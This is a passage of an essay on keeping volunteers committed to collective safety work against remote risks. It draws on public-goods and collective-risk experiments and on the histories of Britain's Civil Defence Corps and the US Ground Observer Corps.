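When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, giving up was sensible. Even if the other five players had already put in 100 euros, a player who paid the remaining 20 would have kept 20, while one who refused could have expected to keep 36 on average. An organiser who treated these players' refusal as apathy and persuaded them to contribute would have lowered their expected earnings.

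At the 90 per cent risk level, players knew that the danger was great and that reaching the target would remove it, yet half the groups fell short. Most of these groups had contributed almost enough and still faced a 90 per cent chance of losing what remained. Belief in the danger and in the remedy was not enough, because players could still hope that someone else would make up the difference.

A threat does not seem to make people more generous in general. In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (2024), Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues ran an online game with 1,280 people in groups of 40. Some groups faced no risk. In the others, each player had a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 40 of their 60 points. Players who faced no risk gave about 59 per cent of the maximum, and those at risk gave only slightly more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.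 But contributions went to an unrelated shared benefit and could not make the loss less likely, so the result is weak evidence on whether people would contribute to preventing a disaster.

### Uncertain targets and imperfect remedies

Real organisers can rarely promise that 120 euros will be enough. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, used a similar game to test what happens when nobody knows the target. Groups that missed it lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

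When players knew that the target was 120 euros, all ten groups reached it, contributing 121 euros on average. In a second version, a draw after the game set the target at one of 13 equally likely values from 0 to 240 euros, and average contributions fell to 101 euros. In a third version, players did not know how likely each value was. The average fell to 83 euros, and group totals ranged from 26 to 118 euros.

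Groups were still cooperating when their average contribution dropped to 101 euros. With 13 equally likely targets, a group maximised its expected earnings by contributing 100 euros, because the chance of meeting a higher target no longer justified the extra cost. Purely selfish players would have given much less. The third version has no such benchmark, but the wide spread suggests that many groups had trouble coordinating. In that version, 40 per cent of players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent when the target was known. Groups that gave more in the first round also tended to give more later, whereas non-binding proposals did not reliably predict later contributions.

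In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) found that groups still cooperated when they did not know how much damage crossing a dangerous threshold would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. An organiser can therefore admit that the size of a disaster is uncertain, but should try to give members a definite goal, such as inspecting all 40 pumps by June. Meeting that goal has to reduce the danger, or the members' effort will be wasted.

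Members may also become discouraged because the work cannot remove all the danger. An experiment in Germany with 180 participants tested this by leaving some risk even after a group reached its target. Six of ten groups succeeded when reaching the target cut the probability of loss from 70 per cent to zero. Eight succeeded when the probability fell from 70 to 20 per cent, and nine when it fell from 90 to 20 per cent. With so few groups, these differences could be due to chance, although players in the last two versions gave significantly more in the final round.

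The same researchers then ran a larger online version with 894 US adults. The risk was always 90 per cent for groups that missed the target, and between zero and 40 per cent, depending on the version, for groups that reached it. In every version, most groups reached the target. Contributions were highest when the remaining risk was around 20 per cent, but the differences were small. Organisers therefore probably need not hide the limits of their work. However, these players knew exactly how much their contributions would help, which members of a real scheme usually do not.

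### Questions that separate the two kinds of disbelief

It is useful to ask each member how likely a disaster is in the next ten years if everyone stops the safety work, and how likely it is if everyone carries on. The first estimate shows how far the member believes in the danger, and the difference between the two shows how far they believe the work reduces it. This is better than asking "Are you worried about floods?", because a worried member may still think that the flood barrier is useless.

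| If everyone stops | If everyone carries on | What the member probably thinks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1 per cent | The danger is small |
| 40 per cent | 39 per cent | The danger is real, but the work is useless |
| 40 per cent | 20 per cent | The work is useful |

If a member in the last row still wants to leave, the organiser should ask how likely a disaster would be if only that member stopped. An answer of 20 or 21 per cent suggests that the member expects the others to carry on, which is the ordinary temptation to free-ride. The organiser should also ask whether the member would stay if the work took half as much time or money.

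Members' reasons for their estimates of the risk matter as much as the estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is small may have seen a new engineering report, or may just have joined after the last accident. The organiser should ask members what they have seen for themselves and what evidence would change their minds. It also helps to check what members do in private, since people's choices can differ from their stated beliefs. For example, a householder who leaves the flood wardens but buys a pump still believes a flood could happen.

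The organiser has to answer the same questions. If the members have better evidence that the danger has passed, the organiser's belief should change.

### Raising alarm

Alarming members is easiest to justify when their belief in the risk has fallen well below what the evidence supports. It can work, at least for a time. After television news covered floods, insurance sales rose in places that had stayed dry, and the Korean War helped the US recruit volunteers to watch for enemy bombers. Because the effect fades, the organiser should use the period of concern to obtain lasting commitments. Gallagher suggests insurance policies that run for several years or renew automatically, so that people stay covered after buying insurance in response to a flood. But he cautions that most homeowners paid 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected losses, and that some may have bought too much cover because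 they were alarmed.

Exaggeration can do more harm than that. If an organiser convinced the ten organisations in the earlier example that a 2 per cent risk was 60 per cent, they would spend 10 million to save less than 4 million in expected losses.

The organiser would also lose credibility. If the true yearly risk is 5 per cent and the organiser says it is 20, members will probably notice. Ten quiet years in a row would happen only about one time in nine if the risk were 20 per cent, but 60 per cent of the time if it were 5 per cent. After a quiet decade, members would have good reason to distrust the next warning, even if it was accurate.

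Organisers can make a remote risk easier to grasp, without exaggerating it, by describing it over a longer period. A constant yearly risk of 5 per cent means a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster in ten years. In six experiments, *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* found that this kind of description made people more willing to protect themselves. The effect persisted when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the results.

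None of this will help with a member who answers 40 and 39 per cent. More alarm might raise both figures without widening the gap between them, and a terrible enough danger can make any remedy look hopeless. Britain's civil defence organisers faced that problem after the hydrogen bomb. Such a member needs to see the barrier hold back water in a test.

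## Stopping one withdrawal from leading to the next

Members can leave one after another even when a survey shows that they believe in the danger as much as ever. Many people contribute only if others do, so when one member stops, some of the rest cut back, and their cuts give everyone another reason to give less.

Most of the evidence comes from games that students or villagers played for money, usually without knowing who else was in their group. Organisations can often see when another has left and ask why, so they may be able to stop a decline sooner.

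### Conditional cooperators and free riders

A conditional cooperator contributes if others do and cuts back when they cut back. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how common such people are by having 44 students in Zurich play the common-pot game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four.

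The students also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to give the amount listed in their table, so the answers could cost real money. Because they played only once, nobody could gain from building a reputation.

Half the students were conditional cooperators. About 30 per cent were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less.

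### How giving unravels

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found that 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders. The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, in groups that changed each round, and said what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

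The main cause was that people only partly matched each other's contributions. On average, a student whose groupmates gave 10 tokens was willing to give about 5. In the researchers' simulations, contributions stayed level when every player gave exactly what they expected the others to give, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when players had the students' real preferences. Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions also fell when every player had the same average preferences, so that nobody was a pure free rider.

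Suppose that each of ten members normally gives 100 to a safety scheme, and one stops. The average falls to 90. If the other nine then each give 90 per cent of the previous round's average, they give 81 each in the next round, and the average across all ten falls to 72.9. A round later it is about 59. It keeps falling by 19 per cent a round, whatever the probability of disaster, because only nine of the ten contribute and each gives only 90 per cent of the previous average (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

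| Round | Average if the tenth stays away | If the tenth returns in round 2 and gives what the others give | If the tenth returns in round 2 and always gives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 81 | 82.9 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 34.9 | 58.2 |

If the tenth member comes back and behaves like everyone else, the decline slows to 10 per cent a round but does not stop. A member who always gives 100 has a much larger effect, because the average then never falls below about 53. Timing matters most when members match each other in full, because the tenth member's return then stops the decline at the level it has reached. That level is 90 if the member returns in round 2 but only 59 in round 6.

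Real people adjust more slowly than the nine in this example. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that a student's expectation of the others' average contribution was

0.415 × what the others gave last round + 0.569 × what the student had expected last round + 0.118

A student who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 5 would expect about 8 in the next round. Because expectations fall gradually, an organiser has some time to bring a member back, or to explain that the member left for a reason that does not apply to anyone else.

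Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) dispute this account of the decline. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, they argue that players mostly learn from experience that they earn more by keeping their money. In some experiments people also "matched" computer groupmates, which suggests that they had misunderstood the game. But Fischbacher and Gächter point to an older experiment in which giving recovered after a restart, which would not have happened if people had simply learned to keep their money. Both processes may be at work. Reassurance about other members will help only those who withdraw because they expect others to, since someone who has learned that they are better off leaving needs a different incentive.

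A large field experiment suggests that the first few rounds matter a great deal. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) describes how 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a contribution game in fixed groups of five, for stakes worth several days' income. Contributions soon split into a high path and a low one, and people rarely moved between them. Groups were very likely to finish on the high path if about 60 per cent of their members gave more than the average early on. People fell from the high path more often than they rose from the low one. Those with more friends in the village were less likely to fall, even though the game was anonymous.

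The 60 per cent figure may partly reflect which groups happened to contain generous people, so reaching it would not guarantee success. But the researchers also estimated that when groupmates gave more or less by chance, people changed their own giving in the next round by almost the same amount. They matched their groupmates more closely than the Zurich students did, which would help explain why both high and low contributions lasted.

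### Making contributions visible

Conditional cooperators act on what they think others are doing, and they often underestimate how many others cooperate. In *Homo cooperans*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026) paired more than 100,000 people in 125 countries with strangers from their own country. Each person could take $100, or take $70 and trigger a $400 donation to climate action if the stranger also chose the $70. Although 69 per cent chose the $70, people guessed on average that only 47 per cent of their fellow citizens would. More people cooperated when the researchers gave them accurate information about others.

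Publishing the contribution rate helps here because the rate is higher than people expect. If members instead believe that 69 per cent of the others contribute when only 47 per cent do, publishing the real figure will probably reduce contributions. An organiser who announces that "only 30 per cent of members filed a report this year" may mean to shame the other 70 per cent, but conditional cooperators will learn that most people have stopped and may well stop too.

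It is therefore worth asking members what they think the participation rate is before publishing it. If the real rate is lower than they think, the organiser can first ask members privately to contribute next year, then announce how many have agreed. The organiser should still give the true rate to anyone who asks, because members who discover that the organiser misled them will doubt the announcement too.

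Letting people see what others contribute may not be enough to stop a decline. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar four-person game with students in 16 cities. After each round, participants saw how much each of the other members of their group had given, but not who they were. Contributions still declined over time in almost every city.

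Publishing names might make more difference, since people care about their reputations, but it matters what else an organiser publishes about them. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* describes an online experiment in which 1,116 participants answered questions about their education, finances and moral behaviour, like those behind real social credit systems. Making such scores available reduced cooperation and trust. A list of which members have completed this year's inspections is much narrower, and people can use it to decide whether to do their own.

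### Talking and pledging

Pledges let members learn what others intend before anyone has to contribute. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested them with 240 students in a version of Milinski and colleagues' collective-risk game. A group that missed the 120-euro target had a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer made the first three rounds of contributions, totalling 36 euros. In some groups, the players could then make non-binding announcements of how much they planned to give, and again after round seven.

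| | Groups that reached the target without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| All players start equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Three richer and three poorer players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each version, these differences could be due to chance. But the players did take their pledges seriously. After the second announcement, they gave on average almost exactly what they had pledged. Groups whose contributions differed more from their pledges were more likely to fail.

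Players in successful groups also gave more in the first round they controlled, averaging 1.92 euros compared with 1.25 in groups that failed. In the unequal groups, the richer players' first contributions averaged 3.17 euros where the group succeeded and 2.06 where it failed. The successful groups may have had more generous people, but it would still make sense for an organiser to ask the members with the most resources to pledge first and pay early.

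Pledges are likely to work less well when members do not know how much the group needs, as in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment with uncertain targets. Members can also make pledges without giving anything up. An organiser should compare each round of pledges with what members actually contributed before asking for another, so that a broken promise leads to a conversation with one member rather than cuts by everyone.

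### Commitments that bind only if enough others sign

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough other people make the same promise. It protects a conditional cooperator, someone who contributes only if others do, from being one of the few contributors.

It can also persuade members who care only about their own losses. Suppose the ten organisations in the earlier example face a 20 per cent risk of disaster and are offered a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign. If one refuses, nobody pays or gains anything. An organisation that would otherwise leave the work to the other nine must now choose between gaining about 2.7 million and gaining nothing.

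The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Three would be enough for each signatory to gain about 0.2 million, but a fourth would then pay 1 million to reduce its own expected loss by only about 0.4 million. The other seven organisations would probably stay out, and the ten together would gain about 9 million instead of a possible 27 million. Requiring all ten to sign avoids this but lets any one member block the scheme. Requiring nine allows for one refusal, although each member would then prefer to be the one that refuses.

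The tables the Zurich students filled in were a form of conditional promise, and half of the students promised to give more if others did. Since most promised less than a full match, the contract should specify each member's contribution rather than let members decide how far to follow the others. Some evidence also suggests that groups will adopt binding rules. Papamichalis and colleagues cite *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) as finding that participants often choose binding agreements or penalties when they can, and that these reduce free riding.

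If an assurance contract needs nine signatures and gets four, everyone learns that most members were unwilling, which may be worse than never having asked. The organiser can reduce this risk by sounding out members privately first. Someone also has to enforce the contributions once the contract takes effect, because otherwise it is just another pledge.

### Penalties from other members

In an ordinary public goods game, a contributor who resents a free rider can respond only by giving less, which hurts the other contributors as well. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay after each round to reduce another player's earnings. Each penalty point cut that player's earnings for the round by 10 per cent and cost the punisher at least one token.

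The 112 students played in groups of four, again with 20 tokens each. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with penalties and 3.2 without. In groups that changed every round, that average was 12.3 with penalties and 1.9 without. Players imposed larger penalties on those whose contributions fell further below the others' average. In the fixed groups, a player who received a penalty for giving less than the maximum gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

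Penalties cost money for both the person who imposes them and the person penalized, so the groups that used them earned less at first. Fixed groups earned more with penalties than without from the fourth round on, but groups whose members kept changing did so only in the last two rounds. A scheme with high turnover may therefore pay for many disputes before penalties bring much benefit.

People can also penalise contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found this in all 16 cities, though it was rare in some. In others, players penalised people who gave at least as much as they did about as harshly as they penalised free riders.

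| City | Average contribution without penalties (out of 20) | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Penalties raised contributions in 11 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Revenge was a likely reason. Players did not know who had penalised them but could guess that it was someone who gave a lot, and players who had just been penalised imposed more penalties on contributors. Contributors were penalised more in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. But a few dozen students in one city are weak evidence about a whole country, and an organiser would learn more from how members have handled past disputes.

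Given these results, members should agree in advance on what each of them will contribute, and only those who fail to provide it should be penalized. Someone outside the dispute should decide whether to impose the penalty. Otherwise, a penalized member may retaliate by penalizing whoever reported the missing contribution.

### Letting people choose a group with rules

People may accept penalties more readily if they have chosen to join a group that uses them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 participants, in groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a community whose members could reward and penalise each other and one whose members could do neither. In the first round, 37 per cent chose the community with penalties, and its members earned less in the early rounds. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined it. They gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens,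 while those in the other community gave 3.2.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The main results held fully in five cities. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants chose the community with penalties in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that community did not earn significantly more than the others. The researchers caution against applying the findings to places with different cultural traditions. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) adds that groups need little costly punishment if people can move between them and have a chance to agree on how members should behave.

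In these experiments, each community's pot paid only its own members, so anyone who refused to accept penalties lost the benefits of the better-run group. But much shared safety work, such as a flood barrier, also protects people who refuse to join. Entry conditions are therefore much better suited to services that an organiser can withhold, such as a private database of test results.

A smaller group with strict rules can also draw effort away from a larger scheme. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, an online experiment with 1,401 people, found that cooperation at the wider level fell when participants could cooperate locally instead. Larger rewards for the wider effort restored it.

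### Ostrom's principles on monitoring and penalties

Ostrom identified eight "design principles" that long-lasting self-organised systems tended to share. One is that the people who monitor the resource and its users are either users themselves or answerable to them. Another is that penalties are graduated, starting small and increasing according to the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

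Both principles make sense if most users are conditional cooperators. Monitoring reassures them that others are keeping the rules, so it helps even when it catches nobody. A small first penalty lets a member know that someone has noticed, without driving away a person who made a mistake or had a bad year. In the worked example, bringing back the tenth member is worth far more than a heavy fine could raise.

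Papamichalis and colleagues summarise several later field tests, all of them on individuals. In Ethiopia, groups that managed forests kept up contributions and followed their rules better where they put effort into monitoring and had more conditional cooperators. Producer cooperatives in Uganda received larger contributions when members elected the monitors who could impose penalties than when researchers assigned the monitors at random. In another experiment, leaders who could impose penalties improved cooperation if they did so fairly and efficiently, but undermined it if they penalised contributors.

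Monitoring is harder when the risk is remote. Farmers who take turns drawing water can easily watch each other because the next in line is already waiting at the canal, but nobody is waiting to use a flood barrier. An organiser can create a similar check by having members inspect the barrier in turn, each signing off the previous member's work before starting their own.

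## Asking people to join: Britain's Civil Defence Corps

Even a scheme that handles withdrawals well loses members to age, illness and house moves, so it has to keep recruiting. Britain's Civil Defence Corps is a useful test of how to recruit when the danger seems remote. From 1949 to 1968 it asked ordinary people to train for an hour or two a week in rescue, first aid and welfare work, to prepare for an air attack that never came. Its organisers tried several very different appeals in the first five years, and enough membership figures survive to compare the results, though only for individuals.

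### Air raid wardens before and after Munich

The Corps copied the volunteer air raid services of the Second World War, which had also struggled to recruit at first. Robin Woolven describes their history in a chapter of *A Brief History of Civil Defence* (Essex-Lopresti, 2005). In 1935 the government made local councils responsible for raising volunteers, but too few came forward. In 1937 it decided it needed one warden for every 500 civilians, or tens of thousands in all. Councils were unwilling to pay for this until a law late that year required them to act and the government agreed to cover 60 to 75 per cent of the cost.

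Newsreels of bombers destroying towns in Spain and China had already shown people the danger. But support for the services rose sharply only in September 1938, during the Munich crisis, when people feared that a dispute with Hitler over Czechoslovakia would bring a massive air attack on Britain. Officials issued 38 million gas masks within days. Many more people volunteered, and by March 1939 Birmingham alone had enrolled over 10,000 wardens. Woolven gives no national count, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The crisis also gave volunteers obvious work, because somebody had to measure every citizen for a mask.

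Some of the goodwill faded quickly. When war began in September 1939 and no bombers came, some people and newspapers complained that the volunteers were doing nothing, and the authorities cut back some of the services.

### Duty and the Korean War

Recruiting for the new Corps began in November 1949, and officials expected wartime veterans to rejoin in large numbers. In *'Civil Defence Gives Meaning to Your Leisure'*, the historian Matthew Grant writes that the first national advertisements, in spring 1950, presented civil defence as "a call to duty" and gave few other reasons to join. The government said little about the danger because it did not want to appear to be panicking or preparing for war. By June 1950 only 31,809 people had joined in England and Wales.

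The Korean War began that month. In July the prime minister, Clement Attlee, warned listeners that the fire in Korea might burn down their own houses. A press campaign in November asked readers when they expected another war and offered answers from "Never Again" to "In One Year or Less". It told anyone who could not honestly choose "Never Again" that they had a duty to start training. Scottish advertisements asked "dare you shirk it?" By June 1951 the Corps had 147,464 members in England and Wales.

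Growth was especially fast in October and November 1950. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the combined strength of the Corps and two smaller services rose from 71,500 to almost 104,000 in that period. Attlee had broadcast an appeal for recruits in mid-October. A minister told the Commons that the recruiting returns could not show how many people had enrolled since the broadcast, and the press campaign began only a few weeks later.

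### Spare time, neighbours and peace

The Corps was still at less than a third of its intended strength. When government researchers asked people why they had not joined, the two main reasons were "Lack of spare time" and "Had enough in the last war". People who gave these reasons were not denying the danger, so telling them again that they had a duty was unlikely to help.

The 1951–52 campaign addressed the first objection. The Central Office of Information, the government's publicity agency, replaced generic figures with photographs and short life stories of real volunteers. One of them, Barbara Barton, attended one lecture a week and still had time for her job, dancing, swimming and cycling. Another volunteer bred pigs and poultry. The Corps grew from 155,642 members just before the campaign to 201,349 nine months later, although the shock of Korea had faded.

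Most of the volunteers in those advertisements had distinguished war records, an odd choice for recruiting people who had had enough of the war. The 1952–53 campaign did not refer to the war and invited people to "Join your neighbours in Civil Defence". One volunteer, Charles Sowerby, explained that his best friends were members and that the badge gave him a real place in the community. These advertisements hardly mentioned attack, and described training as part of an effort for peace.

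Meanwhile, the publicity budget fell from £49,968 in 1950–51 to £35,624 in 1951–52 and £32,480 in 1952–53, and the government stopped making recruiting films. Officials increasingly relied on volunteers who canvassed from house to house. They tried this in pilot areas in 1951–52, extended it across the country in 1952–53 and built the whole 1953–54 campaign around it. National advertising now served mainly to prepare householders for the canvassers' visits.

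Dividing the year's publicity budget by the year's growth in membership gives a cost of about 61 pence per additional member in 1951–52 and 43 pence in 1952–53. Canvassing looks cheap by these figures, but they leave out the canvassers' unpaid hours. The Central Office of Information also warned that only a small proportion of volunteers would be any good at canvassing.

Unlike a poster, a canvasser can respond to a person's objection. A neighbour at the door also shows that someone nearby has already joined, which should matter to conditional cooperators. The official guidance suggested weekend training for people who were short of time. If people thought the world had become safer, canvassers were to reply that this was because free countries had prepared to defend themselves. But the guidance contained no answer for a householder who doubted that civil defence would work.

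### How much the appeals achieved

| Period | Main appeal | Growth in England and Wales | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1949 to June 1950 | Duty | 31,809 | No immediate threat of war |
| June 1950 to September 1951 | Duty, with a warning of war | About 124,000 | Korean War, Attlee's broadcast |
| 1951–52 | Personal stories and spare time | 58,090 | Smaller budget, trials of canvassing |
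| 1952–53 | Neighbours, friendship and peace | 76,123 | Canvassing nationwide, wider eligibility |
| First six months of 1953–54 | The good neighbour's responsibilities | About 17,000 | Easing tension, a damning report by MPs |

The appeal to duty brought in few people before the Korean War and many after the war began, so the appeal cannot explain most of the increase. The appeal and Attlee's broadcast may each have helped persuade alarmed people to enrol.

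There is better evidence that the personal stories worked, because the type of recruit changed as well as the number. At the end of 1950, women made up less than 40 per cent of members. The three national advertisements that autumn had shown nine men and one rather passive woman. Later campaigns featured many women, some of them ambulance drivers, and over the next two years women made up two thirds of all recruits. War news reached both men and women, so it is less likely to explain this change. Grant thinks the new advertisements help explain it.

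The success of 1952–53 is harder to explain. The government had previously refused men under thirty, to keep civil defence from becoming an easy alternative for those who ought to be in the forces. In autumn 1952 it relaxed the age rules, which made about a million more men eligible. Men were roughly a third of recruits, or some 25,000 that year if the proportion held steady. Recruitment rose by only 18,000 from the previous year, so newly eligible men could account for all of the increase or very little of it.

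Recruitment had also started to improve before most of these changes took effect. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, reported an increase of 14,835 for July to September 1952, compared with 9,298 in the same months of 1951 (Hansard, 1952). The autumn campaign usually began in late September. Neither the neighbourly advertisements nor the new age rules can explain much of that rise, although early canvassing might.

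Canvassing did not always work either. It was the main method in 1953–54, yet the Corps added only about 17,000 people in six months, compared with nearly 50,000 in the same period a year earlier. The advertisements had gone back to telling readers what a good citizen should do, and Grant thinks this did not help. Recruitment had already halved when a parliamentary committee attacked the state of civil defence just before Christmas. The canvassers may have enrolled most of the willing people on their first round.

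An organiser could learn more by using one appeal in some districts and a different one in similar districts during the same month. War news and eligibility rules would then affect both groups equally.

### Apathy or an ambitious target

In 1954 the Corps had 322,845 members across the United Kingdom. Grant compares this with a target of 470,000, which would put the Corps at 69 per cent of its intended strength. The true shortfall was probably a little larger, because Maxwell Fyfe's figures from late 1952 imply a target of about 460,000 for England and Wales alone.

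Grant argues that the target made a very large voluntary effort look like a failure. Politicians and journalists usually counted only the Corps. But another 19,974 people belonged to the Auxiliary Fire Service, 41,047 to a reserve of hospital staff and 72,892 to the part-time police, for a total of 456,758 including the Corps. About 150,000 more had joined civil defence units at their workplaces. Even allowing for people who belonged to two services, there were well over 500,000 volunteers. Grant thinks officials expected wartime self-sacrifice from people who now cared more about home, family and leisure, and that calling those people apathetic is too crude.

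Many people at the time disagreed. The Commons debated recruitment in July 1952 (Hansard, *Civil Defence (Recruitment)*, 1952). Maxwell Fyfe said that the Corps, the fire and hospital reserves and the part-time police had 263,458 volunteers between them. He added that nobody need be ashamed of the number, although many thousands more were needed. One MP replied that recruiting was still "well below the safety line". He said his own area, the Soke of Peterborough, had done better than most but had only five recruits per thousand people. He blamed public apathy and the belief that nothing could be done against an atomic bomb.

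Another MP thought potential recruits would want to know whether the Corps needed them, whether it needed them now, and whether their work would do any good. Many people apparently accepted that they were needed, but not that they were needed now, and promised to turn up if war came. An MP who worked in the building trade made this promise on behalf of his industry. But untrained helpers could be dangerous. The MP who opened the debate recalled wartime rescues in which inexperienced volunteers had caused deaths.

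The government was not acting as if war were close. An MP pointed out that it had just refused to release steel for air raid shelters. Maxwell Fyfe answered that the country could not afford to spend what it would if war were imminent. The policy was reasonable, but it gave householders a good excuse to wait. A member also reported in Hansard (1952) that potential recruits feared the state would force them into full-time service if war came.

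The critics' strongest evidence was that the Corps was particularly short of rescue workers and of recruits in the areas most likely to face attack. In West Sussex, a rural district that needed 120 people had recruited 241, while an urban district nearby had found only 190 of the 540 it needed. The government planned mobile columns to bring help from outside, but spare rural volunteers could not simply replace a trained rescue team in a city. A lower national target would not have solved this problem.

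MPs also described what seemed to attract people. In the countryside, where everyone knew each other, a local leader could pick out suitable recruits. One Cornish village became keen on civil defence after it acquired an impressive rescue vehicle, which appeared at all the local fêtes.

### The hydrogen bomb

In the 1952 debate, ministers could plausibly argue that civil defence would save lives. Maxwell Fyfe said that affordable shelters half a mile to three quarters of a mile from an atomic explosion could protect people about as well as wartime shelters had protected them from ordinary bombs. In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. A year later, Prime Minister Winston Churchill spoke of an "immense gulf" between the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and said that there was no absolute defence against the hydrogen bomb. The International Churchill Society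 (1955) reproduces the speech.

The new bomb therefore made the danger more vivid but reduced people's confidence that civil defence could protect them. In 1952, someone might have thought that their family would probably survive an attack with civil defence and probably die without it. By 1955, they might have expected their family to die either way. The government did little to restore that confidence. Grant argues in *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957* that the government's main defence statement of that year stressed the destructive power of nuclear weapons but failed to give civil defence a convincing role.

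Recruitment weakened but did not stop. The Corps in England and Wales gained 16,008 members in the six months to October 1954, bringing it to 325,546. The minister responsible called this progress "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1954). Jaggard (2018) found that membership in Leicester and Leicestershire rose from 3,000 in November 1953 to 4,809 in October 1956. Grant estimates that recruitment in the hydrogen bomb years typically ran at about half its earlier level. Even so, many people joined a service whose main purpose much of the public had stopped believing in.

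### Why volunteers joined and stayed

Grant later interviewed former volunteers in South Wales, the West Midlands and the North-East of England. In *Remembering Civil Defence in Cold War Britain*, he reports that they rarely remembered exactly why they had joined, but when asked, they described a mixture of duty and leisure, from helping the local community to meeting people of the opposite sex. They remembered exercises and evenings in the pub much better than anything about nuclear war. In *Making Sense of Nuclear War*, Grant (2019) notes that none of them gave a well-developed account of how civil defence would have protected people in a nuclear war.

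These memories do not prove that the volunteers joined mainly for fun. By the 1980s many people thought civil defence was ridiculous or a government lie, and Grant thinks that some interviewees emphasised leisure to distance themselves from it. People who enjoyed the Corps are also more likely to answer a newspaper advertisement about it decades later. The interviews are better evidence about why people stayed than about why they joined. Grant suggests that the weekly routine gave members a sense of being useful, so company and duty were hard to separate.

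Members also did some work with visible results. Jaggard describes volunteers who helped after the East Coast floods of 1953, searched for missing people and dug for survivors at Aberfan in 1966, when a collapsing coal tip buried part of a Welsh village. Members could see from this work that their training had some value, although it didn't show that the Corps could cope with a nuclear attack.

Organisers encouraged the social side. Dixon and Moll's study for the US government, *Civil Defense in the United Kingdom* (1964), described local groups that felt like private clubs, with uniforms, recreation rooms and a recruiting brochure that pictured a dance. They thought American officials could learn from the British, who had persuaded about 1 per cent of the population to volunteer. Their verdict was very different from the one in the Commons, but they relied heavily on what British officials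 told them.

### The purge and the end of the Corps

Enrolment figures had overstated how many members were active. In the early 1960s the government imposed new training requirements, made uniforms compulsory and began paying volunteers about £15 a year, mainly to cover their expenses. Officials then removed 90,000 inactive members from the civil defence rolls, roughly one in seven. This weakens Grant's case a little, since some of the half million volunteers of 1954 may also have been inactive.

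Dixon and Moll reported that morale and readiness greatly improved after the changes, and that 35,000 people joined within the year. They could not tell how much of this came from the payment and how much from higher standards. In 1964 the Corps still had 296,000 members. New recruits had to complete 30 to 60 hours of initial training within two years or leave.

The Corps closed because the government stopped funding it. In January 1968 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, announced that the government would abandon it as part of cuts to civil defence that would save about £14 million in the first year and £20 million a year after that (Hansard, 1968). Doubts about whether civil defence would work may also have contributed. One MP welcomed the decision because he thought civil defence in the nuclear age was "an expensive nonsense" (Hansard, 1968).

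The Opposition asked the government to let willing members carry on as volunteers. Ministers replied that even an unpaid force costs a good deal, because it must keep recruiting and run regular training and refresher courses (Hansard's *Civil Defence*). The Corps stood down on 31 March. Many of Grant's interviewees could say little about what they would have done in a nuclear war, but they clearly remembered losing their uniforms and were still angry that the government had discarded something they thought it should have valued.

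## Keeping volunteers active in quiet years: the US Ground Observer Corps

In the 1950s, the US Ground Observer Corps gave its volunteers a job to do straight away, whereas Britain's Civil Defence Corps trained people for work that most of them would do only after an attack. The American observers took shifts on rooftops, hills and fire towers, watching and listening for Soviet bombers, which never came. Radar often missed low-flying aircraft, so observers telephoned their sightings to a "filter center", where volunteers plotted the reports on a large map and passed each aircraft's course to the Air Force.

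The fullest account is an official one, *The History of the Ground Observer Corps* (Volan, 1968). It draws on the files of the Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force that trained the observers and used their reports. Volan is frank about what went wrong. Nearly all the evidence concerns individuals, though some public bodies and companies also ran posts.

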